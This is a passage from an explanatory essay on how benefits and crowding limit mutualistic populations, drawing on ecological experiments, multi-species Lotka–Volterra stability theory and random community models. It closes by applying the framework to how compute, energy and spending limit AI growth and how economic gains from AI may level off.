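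The equilibrium returned when 45% of flowers failed to produce fruit whether or not they were pollinated. Senita cacti drop many pollinated flowers, and the eggs and larvae inside them die, which limits the number of moths. But the cacti also drop flowers when they lack water, so the dropped flowers are not by themselves evidence that this mechanism sustains the partnership. Testing it would require making the cacti drop fewer flowers, perhaps by watering them, and seeing whether larvae destroy a growing share of the fruit.

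### Ants with too many customers

Treehoppers are sap-sucking insects that secrete honeydew, as aphids do. Morales (2000), in *Mechanisms and Density Dependence of Benefit in an Ant–Membracid Mutualism*, studied groups of them on 60 goldenrod plants in Connecticut. Net bags kept out wild predators. Some plants had a sticky barrier to keep ants off, and some received a lacewing larva, which eats treehoppers. The experiment covered all four combinations of ants and predators.

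After seven weeks with predators present, 8.8 times as many treehoppers survived with ants as without them. Even where there were no predators, 2.3 times as many survived with ants, so the ants did more than guard the treehoppers. Morales suggests that ants may help treehoppers feed faster, but did not test this.

Ants helped each treehopper less in larger groups. According to the lines that Morales fitted for plants without predators, a group of 100 treehoppers would shrink to about 63 with ants and 6 without, while a group of 500 would shrink to about 244 with ants and 188 without. The ants thus save about 57 treehoppers per hundred in the smaller group and 11 per hundred in the larger one. Larger groups attracted more ants in total, but fewer per treehopper.

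Morales used groups of whatever size the plants already carried, so the larger groups may have been on better plants. Breton and Addicott (1992), in *Density‐Dependent Mutualism in an Aphid‐Ant Interaction*, avoided this problem in one of their Colorado experiments by setting aphid density themselves. As in Morales's study, ants clearly improved the growth of small aphid populations, but the improvement shrank or vanished at higher densities, where there were also fewer ants per aphid. Ants did not reduce the number of predators at any density, so the weaker benefit in dense populations probably came from having fewer ants per aphid.

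The pattern is not universal. In *Conditional mutualism in a membracid-ant association*, Cushman and Whitham (1989) studied a close relative of the Connecticut treehopper. They found that in 1985 and 1987, young treehoppers in large groups gained more from ants than those in small groups, while in 1986 ants had no significant effect on treehopper numbers. Ant protection can still be scarce enough to cause competition. In *Competition mediating the outcome of a mutualism* (1991), treehoppers that lost protection because of competition for ants produced 92% fewer new adults.

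These experiments are often cited as evidence for effects they did not measure. For example, *Coexistence of coinvading species with mutualism and competition* (Narayanan, Lutz and Shaw, 2025) uses a benefit that levels off as partners become denser, and cites Morales's study as part of the evidence for it. But Morales compared groups with different numbers of treehoppers, so the result supports the second row of the opening table, in which more recipients share a limited service.

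The two forms of saturation differ in how much extra ants would help the treehoppers. Suppose treehopper density is 5 and ant density rises from 5 to 10. With the coefficients from the earlier examples, the benefit rises from 4 to 6 if it saturates with ant density, and from 4 to 8 if it is limited because treehoppers share the ants. Finding out which is right would require adding ants to treehopper groups of a fixed size.

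### Yeast that need each other more or less

Laboratory microbes allow a more complete test because an experimenter can grow each partner alone and count whole populations. In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) used two strains of baker's yeast. One strain cannot make the amino acid leucine but overproduces the amino acid tryptophan, while the other cannot make tryptophan but overproduces leucine. Each day, the researchers diluted the cultures tenfold into fresh medium, so a population had to divide at least 3.3 times a day to survive.

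Adding amino acids to the medium changed how much the strains depended on each other. With 1 micromole per litre of tryptophan and 8 of leucine, neither strain survived alone, but the two survived together. With 8 of tryptophan and 64 of leucine, each could live alone but did better with its partner. With 32 and 256, the strain that needs tryptophan was less abundant with its partner than without it, while the other was hardly affected. As the concentrations rose, the pair went from collapse through obligate and facultative mutualism to parasitism and competition, and finally one strain drove out the other.

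A short model had predicted these outcomes in the right order. For two identical strains, it gives strain 1 a per-capita growth rate of

(N₂ + a)/(N₂ + a + 0.12) × (1 − N₁ − N₂) − 0.5

where a is the amount of amino acid in the medium. The first factor is a benefit that saturates, the second is the room that both strains share, and 0.5 is the loss to dilution. The table gives the densities at which such strains settle.

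| Amino acid supplied, a | Each strain alone | Each strain with its partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dies out | Dies out |
| 0.10 | Dies out | 0.10, if both start above 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

The strains exchange amino acids in the same way in every row, but in the last row competition for space outweighs that exchange, much as competition for carbon did in Meacock and Mitri's simulated bacteria. A benefit coefficient measured in one medium is therefore of little use in another. Similarly, *Orienting the Interaction Compass* reports that grasses in North American grasslands grow larger with fungal partners in phosphorus-poor soil but not in nitrogen-poor soil. Hale and Valdovinos note that mutualisms are more likely than other interactions to shift between benefit and harm.

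Hoek and colleagues also found a way to tell which limit mattered more without growing the strains separately. In poor medium, close to collapse, the ratio between the strains settled quickly, but their total density settled slowly. In rich medium, the strains quickly filled the available room, and their ratio took much longer to settle. So whether the ratio or the total density settles more slowly indicates whether the cultures are short of room or of partners.

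Yeast are a favourable case because Hoek and colleagues used strains that other researchers had engineered to exchange amino acids. The experiment is strong evidence that a saturating benefit and a density limit can operate together, and that the supply of amino acids determines which matters more. It provides little evidence about how often either limit controls wild populations.

### Mistaking a shared resource for a saturating benefit

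The yeast model also shows how an experimenter could confuse the two limits. Suppose strain 1 is rare, no amino acid is supplied, and the experimenter measures how fast it divides at different densities of strain 2. Before losses to dilution, the model gives these growth rates:

| Density of strain 2 | Growth rate of strain 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
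| 0.5 | 0.40 |

At 0.3, the benefit from amino acids has reached 0.71 and is still rising toward its maximum of 1. Anyone who stopped there would see a benefit that levels off at about 0.5, because strain 2 is using up the room that strain 1 needs.

Adding more of the shared resource would distinguish the two explanations. In this model, doubling the available room would move the peak from a density of about 0.25 to 0.38. The peak would not shift this way if the strains did not share a resource and the benefit levelled off because of handling time.

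A model's assumptions can contain a similar confusion. *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms* points out that Holland and DeAngelis's consumer–resource model treats the partners as if they were the resources they exchange. If nectar runs short while plants stay common, plant density no longer indicates how much food a bee can find.

### Do real populations have accelerating crowding?

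If the benefit stays linear, crowding reliably prevents runaway growth only when θ, the exponent on a population's own density, is above 1. Sibly and colleagues (2005), in *On the Regulation of Populations of Mammals, Birds, Fish, and Insects*, estimated θ from a large database of animal counts. They fitted the equation

per-capita growth rate = r(1 − (N/K)^θ)

which is the θ-logistic model with α written as r/K^θ. After they had set aside unsuitable series and very imprecise estimates, 1,780 series remained. On average, 78% of cases had θ below 1, and this form was the more common one among mammals, birds, fish and insects alike.

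Taken at face value, this weakens the case that density limits stop runaway growth, because most of these populations have the kind of crowding that stabilises mutualism least. Some of the estimates were below zero, which means that the harm from crowding has a maximum. Any linear benefit, however weak, would then exceed that harm at a high enough density.

Most of the individual estimates are weak, though. θ differed significantly from 1 in only 613 of the 1,780 series, with 581 below 1 and 32 above. In the other 1,167, about two thirds of the total, the data were compatible with a straight line.

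Counting errors can also produce a low θ. If a population stays constant but the counts vary at random, a lower count tends to follow an unusually high one, which looks like a crash caused by crowding. In a plot of growth rate against the logarithm of density, pure counting error gives a slope of −1. Sibly and colleagues found slopes clearly different from −1 in mammals, birds and fish, but close to −1 in insects. Insects made up 381 of the 674 species, so the slopes don't rule out counting error for more than half of them.

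Sibly and colleagues also argued that decelerating crowding makes populations return slowly from high densities, so the distribution of population sizes should have a long upper tail. They found such a tail in 88% of the series they examined. But ordinary logistic growth with random variation in the growth rate also produces one, so the tail is poor evidence that θ is below 1.

Other ecologists objected soon after publication. *Comment on "On the regulation of populations of mammals, birds, fish, and insects"* argued that Sibly and colleagues had confused continuous-time models with discrete-time ones and that their estimates appeared biased. It also argued that they had neglected feeding relationships and migration, which could produce the same pattern.

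The most damaging criticism came from Clark, Brook and colleagues (2010), in *The theta-logistic is unreliable for modelling most census data*. They showed that when one fits the model to counts, a higher r can offset a lower θ, and vice versa. Most populations in such data fluctuate around their carrying capacity, where the growth curve is nearly straight with slope −rθ/K. One can therefore estimate the product rθ from the counts but learn very little about r or θ separately. The table compares two populations for which rθ = 1.

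| Density | Growth rate if r = 0.5 and θ = 2 | Growth rate if r = 2 and θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1K | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| 0.9K | 0.095 | 0.103 |
| K | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1K | −0.105 | −0.098 |
| 3K | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Within 10% of the carrying capacity, the two populations' growth rates differ by less than 0.01, which no wildlife census could detect. At three times the carrying capacity, a partner would have to add 4.0 to the growth rate to support the first population but only 1.5 to support the second. Mutualism pushes populations above the carrying capacity, so ordinary counts rarely cover the part of the curve that matters most.

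Clark and colleagues conclude that the earlier work did not show that decelerating crowding dominates in nature. Their argument does not make accelerating crowding any more likely, since the same fault would affect estimates above 1. Ziebarth and colleagues (2010) raised a further doubt when they found that regulation of any kind was weak in a substantial portion of 1,633 animal series, a set that overlapped with that of Sibly and colleagues.

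Later measurements have not settled the matter. *Density Dependence in Large Herbivores Inhabiting an Insular Nature Reserve* analysed counts of five grazing species from 2002 to 2023. The effect of crowding accelerated with density in waterbuck and possibly in zebra, although a model with no crowding effect fitted the zebra counts equally well. Blue wildebeest followed the linear form, and blesbok and red hartebeest showed no detectable effect of density. *Evolution of population dynamics following invasion by a non‐native predator* found strongly curved density dependence in experimental populations filmed about every eight days for three months. Even with these data, different combinations of r and θ could fit almost equally well. Measuring r separately, in populations too sparse to be crowded, would remove much of this ambiguity.

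None of these studies set out to compare mutualists with other species, and growth rates estimated from counts of one mutualist also include the effect of its partner. If the two densities rise and fall together in the pair with r = α = 1 and a benefit of 1.2N/(1 + 0.1N), the per-capita growth rate drops by 1 as density goes from 0 to 5, by 3 from 5 to 10, and by 3.8 from 10 to 15. An ecologist who counted only one species would conclude that the effect of crowding gets stronger as density rises, although the species' self-limitation is linear and the curve comes from the saturating benefit.

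The opposite error can occur when recipients share a limited service, because growth then falls quickly at first and more slowly later, as it does when θ is below 1. An ecologist who used that θ in a model with a linear benefit would predict runaway growth for a pair that is bounded. Avoiding both errors requires either holding the partner's density fixed while the population's own density changes, or counting both species and fitting their two equations together.

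## Checking stability when there are many partners

Suppose that S identical facultative species all help each other, and that every benefit is linear. Each species has S − 1 partners, so at equal densities its per-capita growth rate is

r − αN + (S − 1)βN

A community of S species settles only if α exceeds (S − 1)β, and each species then has a density of r/(α − (S − 1)β). With r = α = 1 and β = 0.05, each species has a density of 2 in a community of 11 species and 20 in a community of 20 species. With 21 or more species, the community does not settle.

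| Number of species | Density at which each settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.05 |
| 11 | 2 |
| 19 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 21 | runaway |

Adding species can cause runaway growth even when no individual benefit becomes stronger. With twenty-one species, the combined benefits exactly cancel self-limitation, and all the populations grow exponentially. With twenty-two, they reach infinity in a finite time.

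### The general condition

Real species differ, so let βᵢⱼ be the increase in species i's per-capita growth rate for each unit of species j. Put the self-limitation strengths αᵢ on the diagonal of an S × S matrix A and −βᵢⱼ everywhere else. A joint equilibrium is then a list of densities N that solves

AN = r

where r is the list of growth rates. Facultative species settle together exactly when there are positive numbers v₁ to v_S for which

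αᵢvᵢ > Σⱼβᵢⱼvⱼ for every species i

with the sum running over i's partners. In words, there has to be some mix of densities at which every species loses more to its own crowding than it gains from all its partners combined. Pouchol and Trélat (2017), in *Global stability with selection in integro-differential Lotka-Volterra systems modelling trait-structured populations*, set out the results behind this condition. When it holds, the joint equilibrium exists and attracts the populations from any positive starting densities, as Goh found for two species. When it fails, facultative species have no single joint equilibrium to settle at.

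A computer can check the condition by dividing each benefit by the recipient's self-limitation, βᵢⱼ/αᵢ, and finding the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, which has zeros on its diagonal. The condition holds if this eigenvalue is below 1. The eigenvalue is the factor by which help multiplies at each step through the community, once it has spread among the species. It equals (S − 1)β/α for S identical species and the square root of the loop gain g for any two species.

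A community is stable if each species' summed benefits are less than its self-limitation, but it can also be stable when this test fails. For example, suppose a plant has ten insect partners that do not help each other, and every r and α is 1. Each insect species adds 0.3 to the plant's growth rate per unit of insect density and gains 0.2 per unit of plant density. The plant's benefits add up to 3, three times its self-limitation, but the largest eigenvalue of the benefit matrix is √(10 × 0.3 × 0.2), or 0.77, which is below the limit of 1. The plant settles at a density of 10 and each insect species at 3. With sixteen insect species, these densities rise to 145 and 30, and with seventeen, the populations grow without limit.

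Obligate species also need the second check, that every density in the solution is positive. *Stable Coexistence in Ecologies and Games* (Çelik, Isoldi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear community made up only of obligate mutualists has no stable joint equilibrium, however many species there are and however strong the benefits. If A passes the stability test, its inverse has no negative entries, so multiplying it by growth rates that are all negative cannot give positive densities. Adding partners therefore does not fix the linear model's failure with lichens. Çelik and colleagues also show that suitable higher-order interactions, in which one species changes the effect of another on a third, can create a stable equilibrium for any growth rates and pairwise coefficients.

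### Why testing each pair is not enough

Applying the two-species test to each pair of species does not rule out runaway growth in the whole community. In the example above, all 210 pairs of the twenty-one species pass easily, because β² is 0.0025 and the limit is 1, but the community still runs away.

Three species are enough to show what goes wrong. With r = α = 1 and β = 0.6, any two of them settle at 2.5. All three together have a per-capita growth rate of 1 + 0.2N, so they run away exactly as the pair with β = 1.2 did. The determinant of A, which has to be positive, is

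1 − 3β² − 2β³

The term 3β² comes from the three pairs, and 2β³ comes from loops of help through all three species, in either direction. A pairwise test leaves out the 2β³ term and doesn't add the three pairs' contributions together. According to Çelik and colleagues, a full determinant test must cover every subset of the species, and pairs are only the smallest subsets that involve an interaction.

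If species 1 helps only species 2, 2 helps only 3, and 3 helps only 1, the product of the benefits within each pair is zero. Every pair therefore passes the two-species stability test, however strong the help is, but all three populations grow without limit once each benefit reaches 1.

Field experiments on pairs can mislead in the same way. With β = 0.01, a partner raises a species' density by about 1%, which few field studies could detect, so an ecologist might reasonably record no interaction. Yet 101 such species would grow without limit in the linear model. Removing a species from an intact community gives much more information. In the community of twenty, losing any one species halves the density of the other nineteen.

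### Is mutualism destabilising?

The same condition underlies the older view that mutualism makes large communities unstable. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Allesina and Tang (2011) used the community matrix, which lists how a small change in each species' density affects the growth of every other species near equilibrium. They fixed the type of interaction, drew the matrix entries at random, and found the largest community size at which at least half of the matrices were stable. In one set of simulations, with a quarter of the possible interactions present, the limit was 23 species for mutualism, 72 for interactions of random sign and 482 for predation.

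For mutualism, their criterion requires (S − 1)Cm to be below the strength of self-regulation, where S is the number of species, C is the share of possible interactions that are present, and m is their average strength. This is the identical-species condition with some links missing. Because the effects of mutualism are all positive, their total rises in proportion to the number of species, whereas interactions of random sign partly cancel and their effect rises only with the square root of that number.

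Lewi Stone replied in 2020 that this approach leaves out the densities at which the species settle. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a population responds to a small disturbance at a speed proportional to its equilibrium density. Mutualism raises that density, so it should also speed up recovery. Stone simulated ten species with an average benefit of 0.1 and compared them with ten whose interactions averaged zero. After a sudden loss in one species, the mutualists returned to equilibrium much faster. In communities of 100 species, replacing exploitative interactions with mutualistic ones also sped up the slowest part of the recovery until about 42% of the interactions were mutualistic. Beyond that point, the speed stayed constant.

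Stone's result depends mainly on holding every growth rate at r = 1 while the benefits increase. Other theorists hold the equilibrium densities at 1 and adjust the growth rates to produce them. The table compares the two choices for twenty identical species with α = 1. A shared disturbance raises or lowers the densities of all the species, and an uneven one raises some and lowers others.

| β | Rate of return if every r is 1: shared, uneven | Rate of return if every density is 1: shared, uneven |
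|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 0.025 | 1, 1.95 | 0.53, 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 1, 21 | 0.05, 1.05 |

When growth rates are fixed, mutualism speeds up recovery from uneven disturbances and does not slow recovery from any other kind. Keeping the densities fixed at 1 instead requires the growth rate r to fall to 0.05, which slows recovery from shared disturbances almost to a halt. Stone's choice to fix growth rates is better for studying what happens when species that can live alone begin to help each other, but it excludes obligate mutualists.

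The argument also assumes that every species has a positive equilibrium density. Stone acknowledges that this restricts the average benefit to less than 1/(S − 1), and suggests that assembling a community one species at a time may filter out the combinations that fail. Including the actual densities in the matrix does not change this limit. *The feasibility of equilibria in large ecosystems* (2016) confirms that Allesina and Tang's criterion for mutualism still guarantees stability in that case, provided that all the densities are positive.

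So Stone is right about the speed of recovery, but, as with two partners, the community recovers fastest from uneven disturbances just before runaway growth. Adding one more species to ten identical species with a benefit of 0.1 would cause runaway growth, and in the table's last row, raising β by just over 5% would leave the community with no equilibrium.

### Random interactions and unbounded growth

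Nobody can measure every interaction among hundreds of species, so theorists often draw the coefficients at random and study how the outcome depends on their mean and variance. Let μ be the average total effect on a species when all the others have a density of 1, so that μ is positive when help outweighs harm. Let σ²/S be the variance of each effect, where S is the number of species. In these models, a large community can reach the same equilibrium from any starting point, have many possible end states, some with lasting fluctuations, or grow without limit.

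With no variability, unbounded growth begins at μ = 1, the same condition as for identical species. *Interaction patterns and diversity in assembled ecological communities* (2016) finds the boundary for other cases by calculating where the average density becomes infinite. For very large communities with r = α = 1, in which species i's effect on j is independent of j's effect on i, the calculation gives these values.

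| Variability σ | Average effect μ at which runaway begins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 1.41 | 0 |

At the bottom of the table, help and harm balance on average, but the community is still on the edge of runaway growth. Greater variability in these effects can cause runaway growth even when species mostly harm each other. *Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems* (2019) gives an example with 100 species and an average effect of −4. The populations settle when the variability, σ, is 1 and run away when it is 4.

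This happens because the average interaction changes as species die out. The species that suffer most from the others disappear, and those that remain tend to help each other. In the simulations in *Will a large complex model ecosystem be viable?* (Rohr, Bersier and Arditi, 2025), the average interaction was more positive among the surviving species than in the starting community.

These boundaries describe the limit of infinitely many species. *Generating-functional analysis of random Lotka-Volterra systems* (2024) stresses that individual finite communities can behave differently from others with the same μ and σ. *Generalized Lotka-Volterra model with sparse interactions* (2025) reports that when each species interacts with only a few others, some groups grow forever while the rest stay finite. A total or average density that becomes infinite may therefore come from a small part of the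 network.

Rohr and colleagues also revive Vandermeer and Boucher's argument that runaway growth is a sign of persistence, and apply it to large communities. They capped every species' density at 1,000 and simulated communities with only positive interactions between species. When the original equilibrium was unstable, all the species survived in about half the cases, and nearly all of them died out in the rest.

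That even split results from where the simulations began. Rohr and colleagues chose the equilibrium densities first and then calculated the growth rates that would produce them. With many helpful partners, those growth rates come out negative, so the species are obligate and the equilibrium lies on a threshold between extinction and growth. A small random push is about equally likely to lead to either. Real communities have no reason to start at that threshold, so the simulations give little idea of how often real communities would survive. The survivors' densities are also uninformative because they depend on a ceiling that Rohr and colleagues chose arbitrarily.

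### What saturation puts in its place

*Generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with quenched random interactions and saturating nonlinear response* (Zenari, Ferraro and colleagues, 2025) replaces each partner's density N in the random model with N/(1 + hN), the handling-time curve. Each partner can then provide only a finite benefit, as in Wright's two-species model, and the region of unbounded growth disappears.

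Part of that region becomes stable. Zenari and colleagues found that communities with mostly positive interactions now have a single equilibrium over a wider range of variability than competitive ones do. The range also widens as h increases. If the effects vary too much, the single equilibrium still gives way to many possible states. The outcome at high variability depends on the correlation between the two effects within each pair. In simulations of 800 species with a negative average effect, σ = 5 and h = 0.1, strongly opposed effects gave a single equilibrium. As the correlation rose, the densities began to fluctuate chaotically, with species repeatedly switching between common and rare. At high correlations, they fluctuated only slightly around one of many possible states. Saturation guarantees that densities stay finite, but modellers still have to check whether they settle.

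Zenari and colleagues apply the curve to each partner separately. This makes the mathematics easier but, as they acknowledge, it also makes the total benefit depend on how the partners are divided into species. With h = 0.1, one partner species at a density of 10 provides a benefit of 5 times its coefficient. If the same population is counted as two identical species at 5 each, the benefit rises to 6.7 times the coefficient. A bee has one time budget for all the flowers it visits, so the total benefit should level off.

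The difference matters when there are many partners. The table again uses identical species with r = α = 1 and β = 0.05, and sets h = 0.1 for both kinds of saturation. It also includes the accelerating crowding of the θ-logistic model.

| Number of species | Linear benefit | Each partner's benefit saturates | Total benefit saturates | Linear benefit, crowding with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
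| 21 | runaway | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| 101 | runaway | 41 | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| 1,001 | runaway | 491 | 10.8 | 50 |

All three limits prevent runaway growth, but only a limit on the total benefit keeps densities below the same ceiling (here 11) regardless of the number of species. With the other two, each new partner still raises the maximum density. Zenari and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their calculations by dividing the average effect by the number of species, but an ecologist who uses measured coefficients cannot do that.

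### Nested networks

Plants and pollinators form two-sided networks, in which the benefits run between the groups. These networks are often nested, meaning that a specialist's partners are mostly a subset of those of more generalist species. Allesina and Tang's simulations suggested that nestedness makes a community less stable, contrary to what many ecologists have thought. The limit was 20 species for nested mutualism and 24 for two-sided mutualism without nesting. Allesina and Tang attribute the difference to the generalists, whose benefits add up to more than those of other species.

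*The role of nestedness and saturating feedback in bipartite ecological systems* examines stability in a model with a total benefit that saturates and competition within each group. Saturation removed runaway growth through the links between plants and animals and widened the range of conditions with a single equilibrium. Effects within each group remain linear in this model, so the guarantee against runaway growth does not cover them. Nestedness did not itself add stability. In simulated networks, giving species more partners on average raised both nestedness and survival, while making the number of partners more unequal raised nestedness but lowered survival.

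The same study simulated population dynamics on real networks from a public database, and on randomised versions in which every species kept its number of partners. Among the real networks that were more nested than expected, 56% had lower survival than their randomised versions. This is close to half, which suggests that nestedness itself makes little difference. Because the interaction strengths were random, the simulations would not detect a benefit that depends on how strong and weak links are arranged. For a modeller, the number of partners each species has and the strength of those links matter more than a nestedness score.

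### Delayed benefits

The benefits of mutualism are often delayed. A plant that receives more visits this year may not feed more insects until its seedlings flower. Delays can make populations overshoot, so one might expect them to cause oscillations in large mutualistic communities.

*Synchronization and chaos in complex ecological communities with delayed interactions* (Ferraro, Grilletta and colleagues, 2025) models random communities in which every species responds to the densities that the others had some fixed time earlier. Lasting oscillations appeared only when competition was strong enough, and not at any level of cooperation, including in versions with a nonlinear response. The delay also did not change the parameter region where growth is unbounded.

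Identical species show why. For r = α = 1, oscillations of frequency ω can begin at a delay τ only if

cos(ωτ) = 1/μ

A cooperative community with an equilibrium has μ between 0 and 1, so delays could start oscillations only if a cosine exceeded 1, which is impossible. With μ = −3, by contrast, oscillations begin once the delay exceeds about 2.7 units of time. Under competition, an increase in one species later reduces its own growth, by which time its density may already be falling. Under mutualism, the increase later adds to its growth, which can slow the return to equilibrium but does not reverse it. *Global Dynamics for Lotka-Volterra Systems with Infinite Delay and Patch Structure* (2014) proves a related result for cooperative species that need not be identical: under suitable conditions on the coefficients, they approach a single equilibrium from any positive start, despite the delays.

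Ferraro and colleagues' main model assumes that crowding within a species acts immediately. If crowding also acts late, for example because larvae eat the food that the next generation needs, a population can overshoot and oscillate even without partners. To rule out oscillations, a modeller therefore needs to know how quickly both self-limitation and the benefits take effect.

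## Finding the limits between humans and AI in practice

Testing a model of humans and AI requires each of its terms to stand for something measurable. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, modelled the two as interacting populations, but the measurements have to come from other sources: chip sales, electricity statistics, growth accounting and surveys. These provide fairly good evidence of what is slowing the growth of AI, but much weaker evidence of how people's gains change as AI becomes more abundant.

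### What limits the amount of AI

One possible unit for counting AI is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier.

Self-limitation would appear as a fall in this growth rate as the stock gets larger, and there are signs of this. Epoch AI estimates that new installations in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock tripled in 2025 while installations grew more slowly than that, the stock must have grown faster in 2024, by a factor of nearly 4. The size of the slowdown is very uncertain. If the growth factor for 2025 was between 2.8 and 3.2, the factor for 2024 could be anywhere from 3.0 to 5.4. Nvidia's AI sales had jumped in 2023, so the slowdown may just be the end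 of an unusual spike.

Shortages are better evidence because they show what is running out. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and the International Energy Agency expects a shortage of it to last until at least the end of 2027. In *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, Herbst (2026) reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thinks supply is unlikely to catch up with demand before late 2028.

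Electricity is another bottleneck. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and will use about 950 in 2030. Developers have to wait for grid connections, so some in the United States plan to burn gas on site instead. But turbines are scarce too, and a reliable on-site plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre draws. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the AI chips sold by then needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes.

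*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so in that case money was not the limit. It could become the limit soon. World spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading labs came to use most of the world's AI chips and still wanted to quadruple their computing power every year, this spending would have to more than double annually. Even doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would take it to $32 trillion in 2032, more than a quarter of present world output.

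A constant budget for AI chips would act as a carrying capacity. Suppose it buys 13 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly the number added in 2025, and each chip lasts five years. The stock then settles at 65 million, where purchases only replace the chips that wear out. But AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the same budget would support a larger stock every year.

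Law and public consent mostly limit individual sites. The IEA reports that the number of applications is straining planning systems and that communities are pushing back against data centres. A government could also cap the total computing power in its territory, which would be a deliberately chosen carrying capacity in the strict sense.

Some of these limits are physical, while those on spending and permission are choices. The physical ones mostly restrict how fast AI can grow. Memory factories and power lines take time to build, but the IEA thinks that investment in the bottlenecks could push demand above its central projection after 2030. Data centres would use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, so no physical ceiling on the total amount of AI is in sight. A modeller who estimates α from the shortages of 2026 and treats it as constant would therefore mistake a temporary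 delay for a permanent limit.

### Whether people's gains level off

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2019 that automation may raise output less than expected, because the tasks that are hardest to improve hold back the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They assume that every task is essential and that more of one can only partly make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even with an infinite amount of some tasks.

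Suppose that AI multiplies the output of one group of tasks by x, and that those tasks account for a share s of the economy. If σ is ½ and nothing else changes, total output becomes

1/(1 − s + s/x)

times what it was. Jones and Tonetti take the cognitive tasks that AI might automate to be about a third of the economy. Doubling their output then raises total output by 20%, a tenfold increase raises it by 43%, and an infinite increase by 50%. In terms of the improvement y = x − 1, the gain is

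sy/(1 + (1 − s)y)

which is the handling-time curve that Wright used for mutualists. The remaining tasks limit the economy as the time spent on each flower limits a bee.

The ceiling depends heavily on σ. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, infinitely productive cognitive work raises output by a little under a fifth. At 0.75 it more than triples output, and at 1 there is no ceiling. The calculation also holds the other tasks fixed. If people whose work AI had taken over moved into those tasks, the ceiling would be higher, though still finite.

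These ceilings apply to a fixed set of automated tasks, but that set keeps growing. If 5% of tasks always need people, automating the rest without limit multiplies output by about 3.6 at σ = 0.3, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. If machines eventually take over every task, the model has no ceiling and income becomes infinite in finite time. This happens before 2060 in a version where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. As with the infinite bee population, some limit that the equations leave out would stop the growth first.

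It may be impossible to tell from economic growth which of these cases applies. In the version of the model that continues the historical pattern for American business, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. Ecologists who measure pollination over too narrow a range of visits have the same difficulty.

The estimates are open to dispute. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had already taken over, a step they call heroic. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. The two disagree mainly about how quickly the set of automated tasks expands, and both could be right that AI's benefits saturate for any given set.

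We can see the same mechanism more closely in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

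If the benefits of AI saturate, we would expect a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A laboratory that needs two weeks to test a hypothesis can test at most 26 a year, however many AI proposes. Checking AI's output also takes time. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

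The limit is much higher where a computer can check the results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI will speed up each field to the extent that it can remove bottlenecks in validation, so formal subjects will gain first. AI has already solved open problems in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify the result, but drug discovery has not sped up nearly as much. Robots could raise the limit for experimental work, but the biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall that so far they can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

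The survey is reasonable evidence about where the bottleneck is, but weak evidence about the shape of the curve. It recruited scientists through online panels, which may over-represent frequent AI users, and it asked about only one level of AI use. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports, citing Codreanu, that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, so some may not be worth testing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of the scientists it surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but this forecast is compatible with either a straight line or a curve that levels off. Distinguishing the two would require following the same laboratories as their use of AI grew and counting confirmed findings instead of hours saved.

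The harm from AI need not level off along with its benefits. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links may make AI more dangerous even as they slow its benefits, since breaking a single link can do great damage. For example, someone could use AI to attack the financial system long before AI had automated most of the economy. Similarly, the senita cactus's gain from more moths levels off while the damage from their larvae catches up.

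### What AI still gets from people

AI is currently an obligate partner. Without people, power stations would stop, and nobody would replace broken chips or make new ones. AI may depend on people for some of these things longer than for others.

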